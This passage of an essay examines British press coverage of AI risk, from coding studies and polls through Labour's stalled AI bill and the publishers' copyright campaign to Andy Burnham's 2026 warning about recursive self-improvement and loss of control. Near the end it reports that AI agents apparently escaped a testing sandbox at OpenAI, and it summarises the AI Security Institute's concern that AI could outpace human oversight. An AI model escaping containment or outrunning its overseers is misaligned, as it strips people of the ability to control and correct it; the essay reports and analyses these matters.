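| Allaham and colleagues | January 2022 to October 2024 | 40 terms, including "driverless car" | Kinds of harm, on 18 British sites |

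These four studies could classify the same article differently, and all be correct. Suppose The Telegraph reported that a chief executive had launched a safer chatbot and warned that rival systems might wipe out humanity. Brennen's team would have recorded an industry news peg and an industry source. Roe and Perkins might have classified the headline under danger, Horváthová would have included the article because of the warning, and Allaham's team would have recorded the harm but not who was talking about it.

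The choice of outlets adds to the problem. MailOnline was important in 2018 because it ran so many of the stories about Musk, while The Guardian dominates the British part of Allaham's sample. If stories about discrimination are more common in the later sample, the reason could simply be that it includes more Guardian articles.

Repeating the 2018 coding on the same six outlets, with the same four search phrases and the same rules for pegs and sources, would show whether industry still prompted most of the news. No repeat is known, and Allaham and colleagues mention none in their review of earlier research. A repeat would miss some articles, because by 2023 many reporters were writing "ChatGPT" where they would once have written "artificial intelligence".

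### What Britons told pollsters

Opinion polls can show how much people worry about AI, but they are a poor guide to whether newspapers caused that worry. The results also depend heavily on how the question is asked. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the think tank Rethink Priorities asked people to name the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. People who see AI on a list may choose it even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

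Rethink Priorities put the question to about 1,500 adults between 31 July and 2 August 2024 and weighted the answers to represent the British population. The survey built on earlier ones that asked the same kind of open question, in which about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI. People who named AI did not necessarily expect it to kill everyone, since someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely can still have a view on its most plausible cause.

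A poll from the summer of 2024 also can't show how the front pages of May 2023 affected public opinion, because it has no earlier answers to compare. By then many people had used ChatGPT, heard Sunak talk about the dangers or begun to worry about their own jobs. The survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) does allow comparisons over time, because it followed a 2024 survey in the same six countries, including Britain. It covered the effects people expected generative AI to have on different parts of society. But even the first survey came a year after the extinction statement.

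Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect the danger with their own lives. They work for advocacy and communications organisations and want more public engagement. Mobilisation is a demanding test of the warnings, because a headline can frighten readers without leading them to join anything.

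Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than any of these polls. In both February and June 2024, headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Both of those experiments used American participants, who answered soon after reading, so the results do not show whether someone who saw "AI pioneers fear extinction" on the front of The Times still felt any different a month later.

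## What happened to the coverage after Labour took office?

Keir Starmer's government promoted AI mainly as a source of growth, and it never introduced the law it had promised for the most powerful models. Ministers still warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, but far less prominently than Sunak had. British newspapers criticised several of these decisions, and in a dispute over copyright they campaigned as well as reported.

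Nobody seems to have counted British AI coverage between the election of July 2024 and Starmer's departure two years later. The articles that Allaham and colleagues collected stop in October 2024, less than four months into the new government. Individual articles can show how an outlet covered an event, but not whether growth replaced risk as the usual reason for writing about AI.

### The bill that never came

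Labour's 2024 election manifesto, *Change*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and Computer Weekly quoted the pledge in full. The party kept the Conservatives' focus on frontier AI but wanted legislation, whereas Sunak had relied on voluntary testing.

The headline of LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) shifted the emphasis slightly towards the size of the companies. Labour had picked them out by the power of their models, so its rules would have applied to a small laboratory with an exceptionally capable model but not to a huge company without one.

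The commitment was weaker by July. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), which set out Labour's planned laws, the UK government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of these models. Ritchie and colleagues left out "seek to" when they quoted the sentence, which made the promise sound firmer. The Independent reported at the time that the expected AI bill had not been announced and that the government's intentions remained largely unclear.

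The delay to the AI bill left reporters without a publication date, text or vote to cover, so the Guardian relied on unnamed sources. Courea (2025), in *No hard proposals' UK bill was delayed by Trump re-election*, cited three Labour sources who said that ministers had meant to publish a short bill before Christmas. The newspaper reported that the government was now delaying it to align itself with Donald Trump's administration. A month later Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, suggested a similar motive, according to Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

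Ritchie and colleagues suggest a related reason, the fear of losing investment from companies that could easily go elsewhere. They quote Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, who said that some of these companies were spending more on innovation than the British state and that dealing with them took "a sense of statecraft". In opposition, Kyle had attacked Sunak for failing to act.

In the spring of 2026, Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech* complained of some 20 months with no bill, no consultation and "very little comment". Indexing would predict the lack of comment if neither main party's leader was pressing for a law, but one columnist's impression is weak evidence of what newspapers printed. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, did not include an AI bill either (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The pledge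 was still unfulfilled when Starmer left office. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urged the next prime minister to keep it, arguing that the dangerous capabilities Labour could only imagine in 2024 had now arrived.

### Potholes, strokes and data centres

*PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025), delivered on 13 January, began with Deb Kelly, a prison officer who had collapsed with a stroke. Doctors used AI to find the blood clot, and the procedure took less than three minutes. Starmer then talked about lesson plans, missed hospital appointments and potholes before turning to data centres. The examples suited newspapers because each could be explained in a sentence to someone who had never heard of a language model.

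The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) prompted the coverage. Matt Clifford wrote the plan. His television interview in June 2023 had led to the headlines about AI killing "many humans". Starmer accepted all 50 of his recommendations and made him an adviser in Downing Street.

In its press release, the UK government called this a "marked move from the previous government's approach". In *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the law firm Hogan Lovells also noted a change of tone, from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". Starmer said the last government was right to set up the AI Safety Institute but wrong to concentrate on safety and leave the rest to the market.

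Labour's message on AI was similar to the Conservatives'. Starmer promised that Britain would be "one of the great AI superpowers", much as the Conservatives' white paper had, and his plan to "test and understand AI before we regulate it" is hard to distinguish from Sunak's refusal to rush into regulation. The clearest change was in what the Prime Minister put first. Sunak's speech of October 2023 included the whole extinction statement, while Starmer's had a few lines on safety and did not mention extinction.

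Some articles focused on the government's promises. The Week's *How could AI-powered government change the UK?* repeated the promise to "mainline" AI "into the veins" of the country, and quoted The Guardian on uses from "spotting potholes to freeing up teachers to teach". Other articles also raised doubts. The Independent asked in an explainer whether the plan would put people's privacy at risk, since Clifford wanted the government to open public data to AI researchers. Big Issue, the magazine sold by homeless and vulnerably housed people, reported that experts broadly welcomed the plan but warned of "huge risks".

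Big Issue reported that AI could bring the economy £47 billion a year if the country "fully embraced" it, and The Independent gave Clifford's figure of an extra £400 billion by 2030. Both are forecasts that depend on how widely people adopt the technology. The £14 billion of investment that Starmer announced in the speech consisted of company commitments, with £12 billion from Vantage Data Centers and £2 billion from Nscale.

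A coder using the Reuters Institute's approach would probably classify a story about the plan as prompted by the government, even if the news was that two companies were going to build data centres. Musk's appearances at Bletchley were difficult to classify for the same reason. Companies had mostly announced their own investments in 2018, but now the Prime Minister was announcing them and political correspondents were reporting it.

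AI's effect on jobs could support either a hopeful story or a worrying one. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, spoke at a summit on AI adoption that the government had planned for the summer of 2026. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, she cited 15,000 jobs being created in special zones for data centres and other AI projects, then admitted that "some jobs are at risk" and that this deeply concerned the public. Sarah O'Connor had told the Lords in 2017 that Financial Times readers had much the same concern.

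### Refusing to sign in Paris

The third summit in the series that began at Bletchley took place in Paris in February 2025. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but Britain and the United States did not.

The government said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Taken at face value, the objection was that the text was too weak on danger. But the American vice-president, JD Vance, had just told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and the BBC gave his reasons directly after Britain's. Readers could easily conclude that Britain had declined for American reasons, which Downing Street denied.

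Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to see what the government disagreed with in the statement. This was a fair challenge, since the government said it agreed with much of the statement.

Other outlets emphasised different consequences of the refusal. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, written for a business readership, described a widening gap between US and EU economic approaches. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* called the refusal a "snub" and a blow to hopes of a concerted approach to regulation. Neither article opened with extinction, and the Paris statement gave them little reason to.

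The BBC's choice of sources differed from the pattern of 2018. It quoted politicians, officials, Birtwistle, Full Fact (a fact-checking charity) and UKAI (a trade body that supported the government's decision). No chief executive of an AI developer appeared. Full Fact had issued a press release arguing that Britain was risking its credibility as a leader on safe AI. *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (Full Fact, 2025) lists the BBC, The Guardian and Computer Weekly among the outlets that used it. The BBC article shows how quickly a charity's prepared quotation could reach the news, though one article can't show that the old dependence on company sources had ended.

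### From safety to security

Three days later, on 14 February, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He explained the change in a press release and more fully in a speech, and the difference between the two explanations affected the coverage.

The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. It said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech" and announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services. It did not mention loss of control.

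In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle began by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists". But he later said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Ten days afterwards, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) repeated the warning that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them.

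Set out in order, the official texts show the promise of law fading while the danger remains:

| Date | Text | Law for the most powerful models | Dangers mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Labour manifesto | Binding regulation | Models must be developed safely; sexually explicit deepfakes |
| July 2024 | King's Speech | Government will "seek to establish" legislation | None in the sentence on AI |
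| 13 January 2025 | Starmer's speech | Test first, regulate later | Unspecified "safety risks" |
| 14 February 2025 | Press release on the institute | None | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse |
| 14 February 2025 | Kyle's speech in Munich | None | The same, plus loss of control |
| 24 February 2025 | Kyle's statement to Parliament | None | Misuse, plus dangers from the models themselves |

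Most of the reporting covered what the institute was giving up. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Birtwistle and Full Fact's Andrew Dudfield, both of whom the BBC had quoted about the Paris summit earlier in the week. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. The article noted that Sunak had set up the institute to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

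Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile fully with Sunak's description of what the institute was meant to do. Kyle also told Parliament that his department was dealing with bias through a separate programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Before that statement, The Independent had quoted Birtwistle, who was unsure whether anyone would pick up the work.

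The renaming also complicates the argument that concern about existential risk had drawn attention away from present harms. Kyle reduced the attention given to discrimination while he was mocking doomsayers and promising growth, so talk of extinction can hardly have been the only reason it received less. He also gave more attention to present harms that were crimes, including fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

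Two trade publications covered the announcement differently. In *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand*, for the start-up news site Sifted, Coulter (2025) put the Anthropic partnership in the headline and contrasted Labour's attitude with the alarm of 2023. The Independent did not mention Anthropic, although the company was now both the government's partner in public services and a developer whose models the institute tested. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime. This was wrong, as Kyle's speech showed.

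The Independent's article listed "the risk of AI becoming autonomous" among the institute's existing work, but it did not report Kyle's remark about losing control, which a reporter could have used as an alarming quote from a minister. The remark contained no hedge, unlike the similar one by Sunak that HuffPost UK had put in a headline, though Kyle said only how bad the outcome would be, not how likely. The most likely explanation for the omission is that the press release highlighted bias and crime, and critics were ready to talk about bias.

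### The same front page

The newspapers' own dispute with the government concerned the material that AI companies use to train their models. Much of it is under copyright, including news articles. In a consultation that opened at the end of 2024, ministers set out four options, which Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) summarises:

- leave the law as it was
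- require a licence in all cases
- give AI companies a broad exemption from copyright
- give them a narrower exemption, under which owners could opt out and developers would have to be more open about what they used

The government preferred the last. A newspaper that did nothing would therefore be allowing companies to train on its articles without paying.

On 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed, rival newspapers covered their front pages with the same message, "Make It Fair". Nation.Cymru listed seven national dailies that carried it, from the Daily Mail and The Sun to The Mirror, along with regional papers. Printweek's *'Tech giants should not profit from stolen content'* called such co-operation extremely unusual. Maher (2025), in *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition*, published in the trade publication Press Gazette, named only the Financial Times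 and the Racing Post as apparent exceptions. Even so, the Financial Times's policy chief had told Parliament that the proposals were "a huge mistake".

The publishers wanted the government to confirm that existing copyright law applied to AI and to make developers disclose what material they had used, so that publishers could charge for licences. Owen Meredith, head of the publishers' trade body, the News Media Association, set out both demands in the Make it Fair campaign's press release. The wraps also carried a code that readers could scan to write to their MP.

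The wrap's message was that the government wanted to let technology platforms use British work "without our permission or payment". It left out the opt-out, the main thing the government was offering creators in return. Publishers argued that it would be impractical to approach every AI company and that the burden should fall on whoever wanted the material. The Sun made this case in an editorial, comparing the opt-out to leaving a note asking the Hatton Garden burglars to spare the gold.

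The campaign also described generative AI as an "existential threat" to the creative industries. This gave the phrase a third meaning. It had already been used for human extinction and, by Kamala Harris, for harm to individuals, such as an old man losing his healthcare. Counts of British articles containing "existential" and "AI" can therefore mislead, because some from early 2025 are about the survival of newspapers.

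### When the reporter has a stake

The papers agreed across their usual political divisions. The Guardian suggested that ministers had "had their heads turned by the promise of new data centres", The Times warned of a "data Wild West", and MailOnline called the proposal "Big Tech's great brain robbery". Their agreement is weaker evidence that they were right than it would otherwise be, because they all stood to gain.

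Most of the material Maher quotes came from editorials, columns and letters from editors, where readers expect a newspaper to give its own view. But the Daily Star quoted its own editor in a news story as saying that the paper faced "an uncertain future" unless the government backed its right to payment. Reporters are supposed to test what a source tells them, and few would want to challenge their own boss. The 2018 categories also fit this story badly, because the newspaper's own industry supplied both the reason for the story and the quotation.

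Publishers can make a good case for what they did. They declared their interest. The editor of the Daily Express told readers that the campaign was meant "to protect our industry and its readers", and the Star's editor spoke of "our stories". People outside newspapers shared the complaint. More than 1,000 musicians put their names to a silent album in protest, and the BBC, ITN, Sky and Channel 4 made a joint submission against the opt-out.

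Meredith argued mainly that copyright pays for reporting, so readers also lose if AI companies can take articles for free. That seems right. If an AI company's chatbot can summarise an investigation without the company paying for it, the next investigation, which might be into AI, is harder to fund. The argument does not establish how much a company should pay or whether the money would go to reporters.

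Some publishers had already sold licences. The Financial Times announced an agreement with OpenAI in April 2024, and The Guardian announced one on 14 February 2025, eleven days before the campaign. These deals support the publishers' claim that licensing is practical. They also mean that some newspapers were taking money from a company they reported on while others were seeking it.

Readers could discount the wrap because its purpose was obvious, but they can't easily tell whether a paper's interests have shaped an ordinary report about a chatbot's mistakes or an AI company's losses. Nobody seems to have tested whether the dispute made such reports harsher, or whether a licence made them gentler. Researchers could compare coverage of OpenAI before and after each deal, using papers without a deal as a control. They would struggle to find a large British outlet with no stake, since even the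 BBC had joined the lobbying.

### How the copyright dispute ended

The government eventually backed away from the opt-out without settling on a replacement. By May 2025 sources close to Kyle were describing it as only one of several options, according to Computer Weekly. On 18 March 2026 Kendall (2026) told Parliament that the government no longer had a preferred option, because the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out. She promised a consultation on digital imitations of people, a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, a review of how creators can control the use of their work, and a working group on smaller creative businesses.

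The Scottish magazine Holyrood reported the government's decision under the headline *AI copyright opt-out scrapped as UK Government seeks more time for reform* (Paterson, 2026). "Scrapped" was a little strong, as Computer Weekly still listed an exemption with an opt-out among the options under consideration. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *UK government opts out of its (previously) preferred proposal* that ministers were largely putting off their decisions. The publishers had stopped the change they feared, at least for the time being, but had not obtained the disclosure rules they wanted.

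This is better evidence that newspapers influenced AI policy than anything from 2023, when the case rested mostly on timing. The papers made a public demand, ministers moved in the direction they wanted, and Kendall gave opposition from the creative industries as the reason. But newspapers were only one part of that opposition, and the effect of their front pages can't be separated from the rest. Musicians had campaigned alongside them, and in the House of Lords Baroness Kidron had won a vote to make AI companies follow British copyright law wherever they were based.

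Kendall still defended growth in the same statement, rejecting the idea that Britain must choose between its AI sector and its creative industries. She repeated Starmer's line that the country should be an "AI maker, not an AI taker".

### Extinction without the Prime Minister

British news outlets still covered existential risk under Starmer, but the Prime Minister no longer spoke about it. Some of the best-known events that prompted coverage again came from outside government, as they had before ChatGPT.

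In September 2025 the American researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot choose exactly what goals an AI system acquires in training. They also argue that a machine far more capable than people would pursue its goals whether or not people survived, and that people could not stop it. The Guardian reviewed the book under a headline about how AI could kill us all.

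Book reviewers have to explain and judge an argument, which reporters could hardly do with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. So readers of the books pages, though presumably fewer, may have learned more about how extinction might happen than front-page readers had two years earlier.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Geoffrey Hinton and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex signed the statement, and the Guardian named Harry and Meghan in its headline.

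The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one. This is unsurprising, because they could support reducing a risk while running an AI company, but this statement called for a ban on their main project. That demand is hard to reconcile with the theory that talk of extinction is advertising for the industry. Celebrities now drew the attention that company heads had drawn before, though the royal couple were no better placed than the company heads to explain the danger.

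Politicians outside the government also took up the subject. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that more than 100 MPs and peers from different parties were calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems, in a campaign organised by the pressure group ControlAI. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith. They wanted roughly what Labour had promised in its manifesto. From Bennett's version of indexing, we would expect more coverage once mainstream politicians disagreed in public, and the campaign at least gave political reporters familiar names to quote.

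All three examples come from The Guardian, which was already an exception in 2018. They show that one national paper still published serious coverage of the subject, but not how often it appeared in the Daily Mail or The Sun. The simplest way to find out would be to repeat Horváthová's search, with the same words and newspapers, for each month from July 2024 to July 2026. Researchers would have to remove articles about the possible extinction of the newspaper industry.

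## Did the language of 2023 return under Andy Burnham?

Warnings about losing control of AI returned to the Prime Minister's speeches in the autumn of 2026, and on 2 December a news agency reported that the AI minister was worried about human extinction. But Andy Burnham's warning was more specific than Sunak's. It came from the government's own testing body and concerned companies using AI to build their next models. The closest resemblance to 2023 was the remedy, which was again an international agreement rather than a British law.

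### The letter and its caveat

On 30 November Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee, a panel of MPs that questions the Prime Minister, that AI was at a "tipping point" and could do significant harm. In its press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems.

Burnham's tipping point was recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains how this might happen. AI agents at the leading companies already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. More capable models could do more of this research, which could produce still more capable models. New abilities might then arrive faster than anyone could measure them or test safeguards. People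 could lose control without any machine rebelling, because their checks had fallen too far behind. The primer adds that people still set research priorities, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Burnham's source was a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated 29 November. Self (2026) quotes several passages in *Burnham*, a report for Politics.co.uk. The institute's leaders believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they said they "remain highly uncertain". They knew of "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. That is a reason to prepare early, but it makes the warning hard to test, since reassuring figures would not refute it.

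Burnham read the institute's caveat aloud, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), softened the caveat to say the institute "is not certain", which could describe somebody who is 90% sure. The press release said that the world "could be approaching" such a moment but left out the institute's statement of uncertainty, so a reporter who used only the release would not have known how unsure the experts were.

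### The attack on the benefits system

Four days before the hearing, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took its online services down after a cyberattack. The department pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, so the attack connected AI risk to an institution nearly every reader had heard of. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026), written for the technology site The Next Web, opened with the attack and then turned to the danger of AI escaping human control.

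Burnham discussed both subjects at the hearing, and the press release used the attack to show why the government had to keep people safe at home, so reporters did not invent the connection. But the attack is poor evidence of loss of control. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, called it deliberate and malicious, which suggests that the AI tools did much what their user intended.

Even AI's role was unclear. In *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, in the cybersecurity site The Record, Martin (2026) noted that Burnham first said the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, then said "we are confirming" it. Downing Street said only that the evidence "suggested" it. Nobody explained whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself, and the government did not name a suspect or the agency that made the assessment.

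Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Martin added that, according to the centre, these attacks did not exploit new kinds of weakness. AI seems to have made a familiar crime more common, which is serious but counts as a present harm.

### Who warned and who replied

"Warns" was the usual headline verb. It appeared in PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026), the headlines on the two agency reports, and Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026), written for the trade site ITPro. Constantin and Martin, who led with the cyberattack, used "says". The choice matters a little because "warns", unlike "says", tends to imply that the danger is real.

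Self, Martin and the two agencies quoted no independent scientists, campaigners or company executives in reply. Their sources were politicians, government departments and other public bodies. The Associated Press included one opposing view, from President Donald Trump, who had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the Reuters Institute's 2018 sample, government had supplied only 5 or 6% of sources. Four quick reports of a parliamentary hearing are bound to rely more on official sources than eight months of general coverage, so the contrast does not establish a trend.

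The absence of company executives is also slightly misleading, because some of the evidence came from a company. The institute's letter cited a figure from Anthropic, whose models had led 26% of its research work in August with a human watching, according to Constantin. A coder counting quotations would have recorded a government source.

The word "extinction" reappeared two days later in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026), a Press Association report published by Nation.Cymru about Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. Lynch wrote in the first sentence that Narayan had "suggested" he was worried, but the headline made the remark sound more definite, much as headlines had done with Matt Clifford's interview in 2023. Reporters often use "suggested" when a minister has agreed with part of a question without volunteering the words, which may be what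 happened here.

On the same morning, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) in The Week. The advice is sensible if a bank's systems go down for a few days, but it would not help against extinction. Readers were hearing about both dangers from the same minister, with little help in telling them apart.

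Burnham tried to reassure people too. He told MPs that it was not "all doom" and, like Sunak in 2023, said he did not wish to be alarmist. Reuters reported these remarks near the end of its article.

### What had changed since 2023

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Scientists and company heads, then Sunak | A company researcher and campaigners, then the institute and Burnham |
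| How people might lose control | Often unexplained, or through a general superintelligence | AI takes over the research that produces new AI |
| Evidence | Experts' signatures and rapid progress | The institute's tests, company figures and a cyberattack |
| Companies | Their heads met Sunak and signed the extinction statement | Burnham questioned two of their heads by telephone |
| Remedy | A summit, government testing and no new law | A G20 agreement, independent checks and no AI bill in the announcement |

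British readers had already encountered the mechanism in May 2023, when the BBC ended its article on Geoffrey Hinton by comparing AI to a speeding train that might one day build its own tracks. Companies were now measuring the kind of work that metaphor described.

Woollacott reported the institute's own finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months. Starting from one-hour tasks, AI could complete tasks of nearly three hours a year later at the slower rate, and more than five hours at the faster rate. These figures are much better evidence of rapid progress than a list of signatures, but they do not show that people are losing control. Neither does Anthropic's 26%, which measures how much research the company delegates.

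The government was also less dependent on companies for advice. It had set up the institute partly to fill gaps in its own understanding, according to its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. By 2026 the Prime Minister could ask his own experts. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had previously been the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the AI Security Institute.

The same company heads still had access to the Prime Minister, though. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to Sunak's 2023 meeting with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November, the day before the date on the institute's letter, and planned to speak to Altman. Downing Street said he had "pressed" them about their research and the pace of progress, but it did not publish their answers.

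Clifford, who had advised Sunak and Starmer, was by then taking a senior job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. The House of Commons science committee called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter. The appointment justifies scrutiny of the companies' influence, but it is not evidence that Anthropic wrote Burnham's warning.

### A compact in 2027, but no AI bill

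Burnham wanted the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosted its summit in November 2027. The compact would have four principles, which the government called guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
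- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

The third principle would go further than the voluntary testing agreed at Bletchley if governments made it compulsory, but the press release only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the summit to act, and the institute was due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Trump's opposition was a difficulty. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Burnham had offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the United Nations in September, hours after Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence.

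The announcement did not include the bill on the most powerful AI models that Labour had promised in 2024. It mentioned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but that mainly regulates organisations that hackers might attack, such as energy and water companies. If a law on AI models had to wait for the compact, it would come more than three years after the promise.

Others had already argued against waiting. Ritchie cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. In September, a PoliticsHome opinion piece, *We must legislate to ensure the AI revolution delivers for us all* (2026), called for legislation. The Open Rights Group also asked for legislation in *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI*, but it wanted to ban predictive policing, mass facial recognition and some automated decisions about welfare and asylum. The group had helped to organise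 the open letter criticising the Bletchley summit, and its priorities had hardly changed since.

Supporters of a law therefore disagreed about what it should cover. So did the government, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, published by openDemocracy in October. These critics all wrote before Burnham's statement.

Some of the guardrails do not need to wait for international agreement, though there is a reasonable case for seeking it first because most of the developers are foreign. Parliament could require developers selling their models in Britain to report serious incidents, and ministers could then present the scheme to the G20 as a working example.

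### Did the coverage follow Burnham?

If journalists' coverage of AI follows what ministers say, stories about loss of control should have increased after 30 November. They may well have, but such stories were already appearing. Soon after Burnham took office in July, PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, another opinion piece, warned that developers might be unable to control their most advanced systems.

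In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, then asked Burnham about that report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". The newspaper's report had helped bring the subject to the Prime Minister's attention, and his answer then became news.

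Later that month, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because AI agents had escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Two days later, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported Narayan's response to warnings of an "extinction-level event". On 18 November, campaigners attacked Anthropic over recursive self-improvement in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), twelve days before Burnham used the term. Burnham, who had introduced the subject of AI, told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly it had grown as an issue since July.

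Official warnings had also come earlier in the year. In April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models could find software weaknesses that once took rare expertise to find. In May, the AI Security Institute published a report on whether AI would become harder to oversee. So the government was not simply reacting to the autumn's headlines, even if Burnham's own interest grew with them.

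Indexing better explains the range of views in the coverage. In the reports by Self, Martin and the agencies, only the American president rejected guardrails outright. Reporters could write a balanced story about two governments without interviewing a sceptical scientist.

Three days of coverage are too few to separate these influences, because Burnham spoke in the same week as a cyberattack that would have put AI in the news anyway. Political sites, trade publications and agency reports are also a poor guide to how the Daily Mail, The Sun or the BBC treated the warning. To test this properly, researchers would need to count stories about loss of control each day in a fixed set of outlets, from at least April 2026 until well into 2027. A rise after ministers' speeches but not after events such as the OpenAI escape would suggest that the government was leading the coverage, while a rise after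 such events even when ministers said nothing would suggest that the events were responsible.
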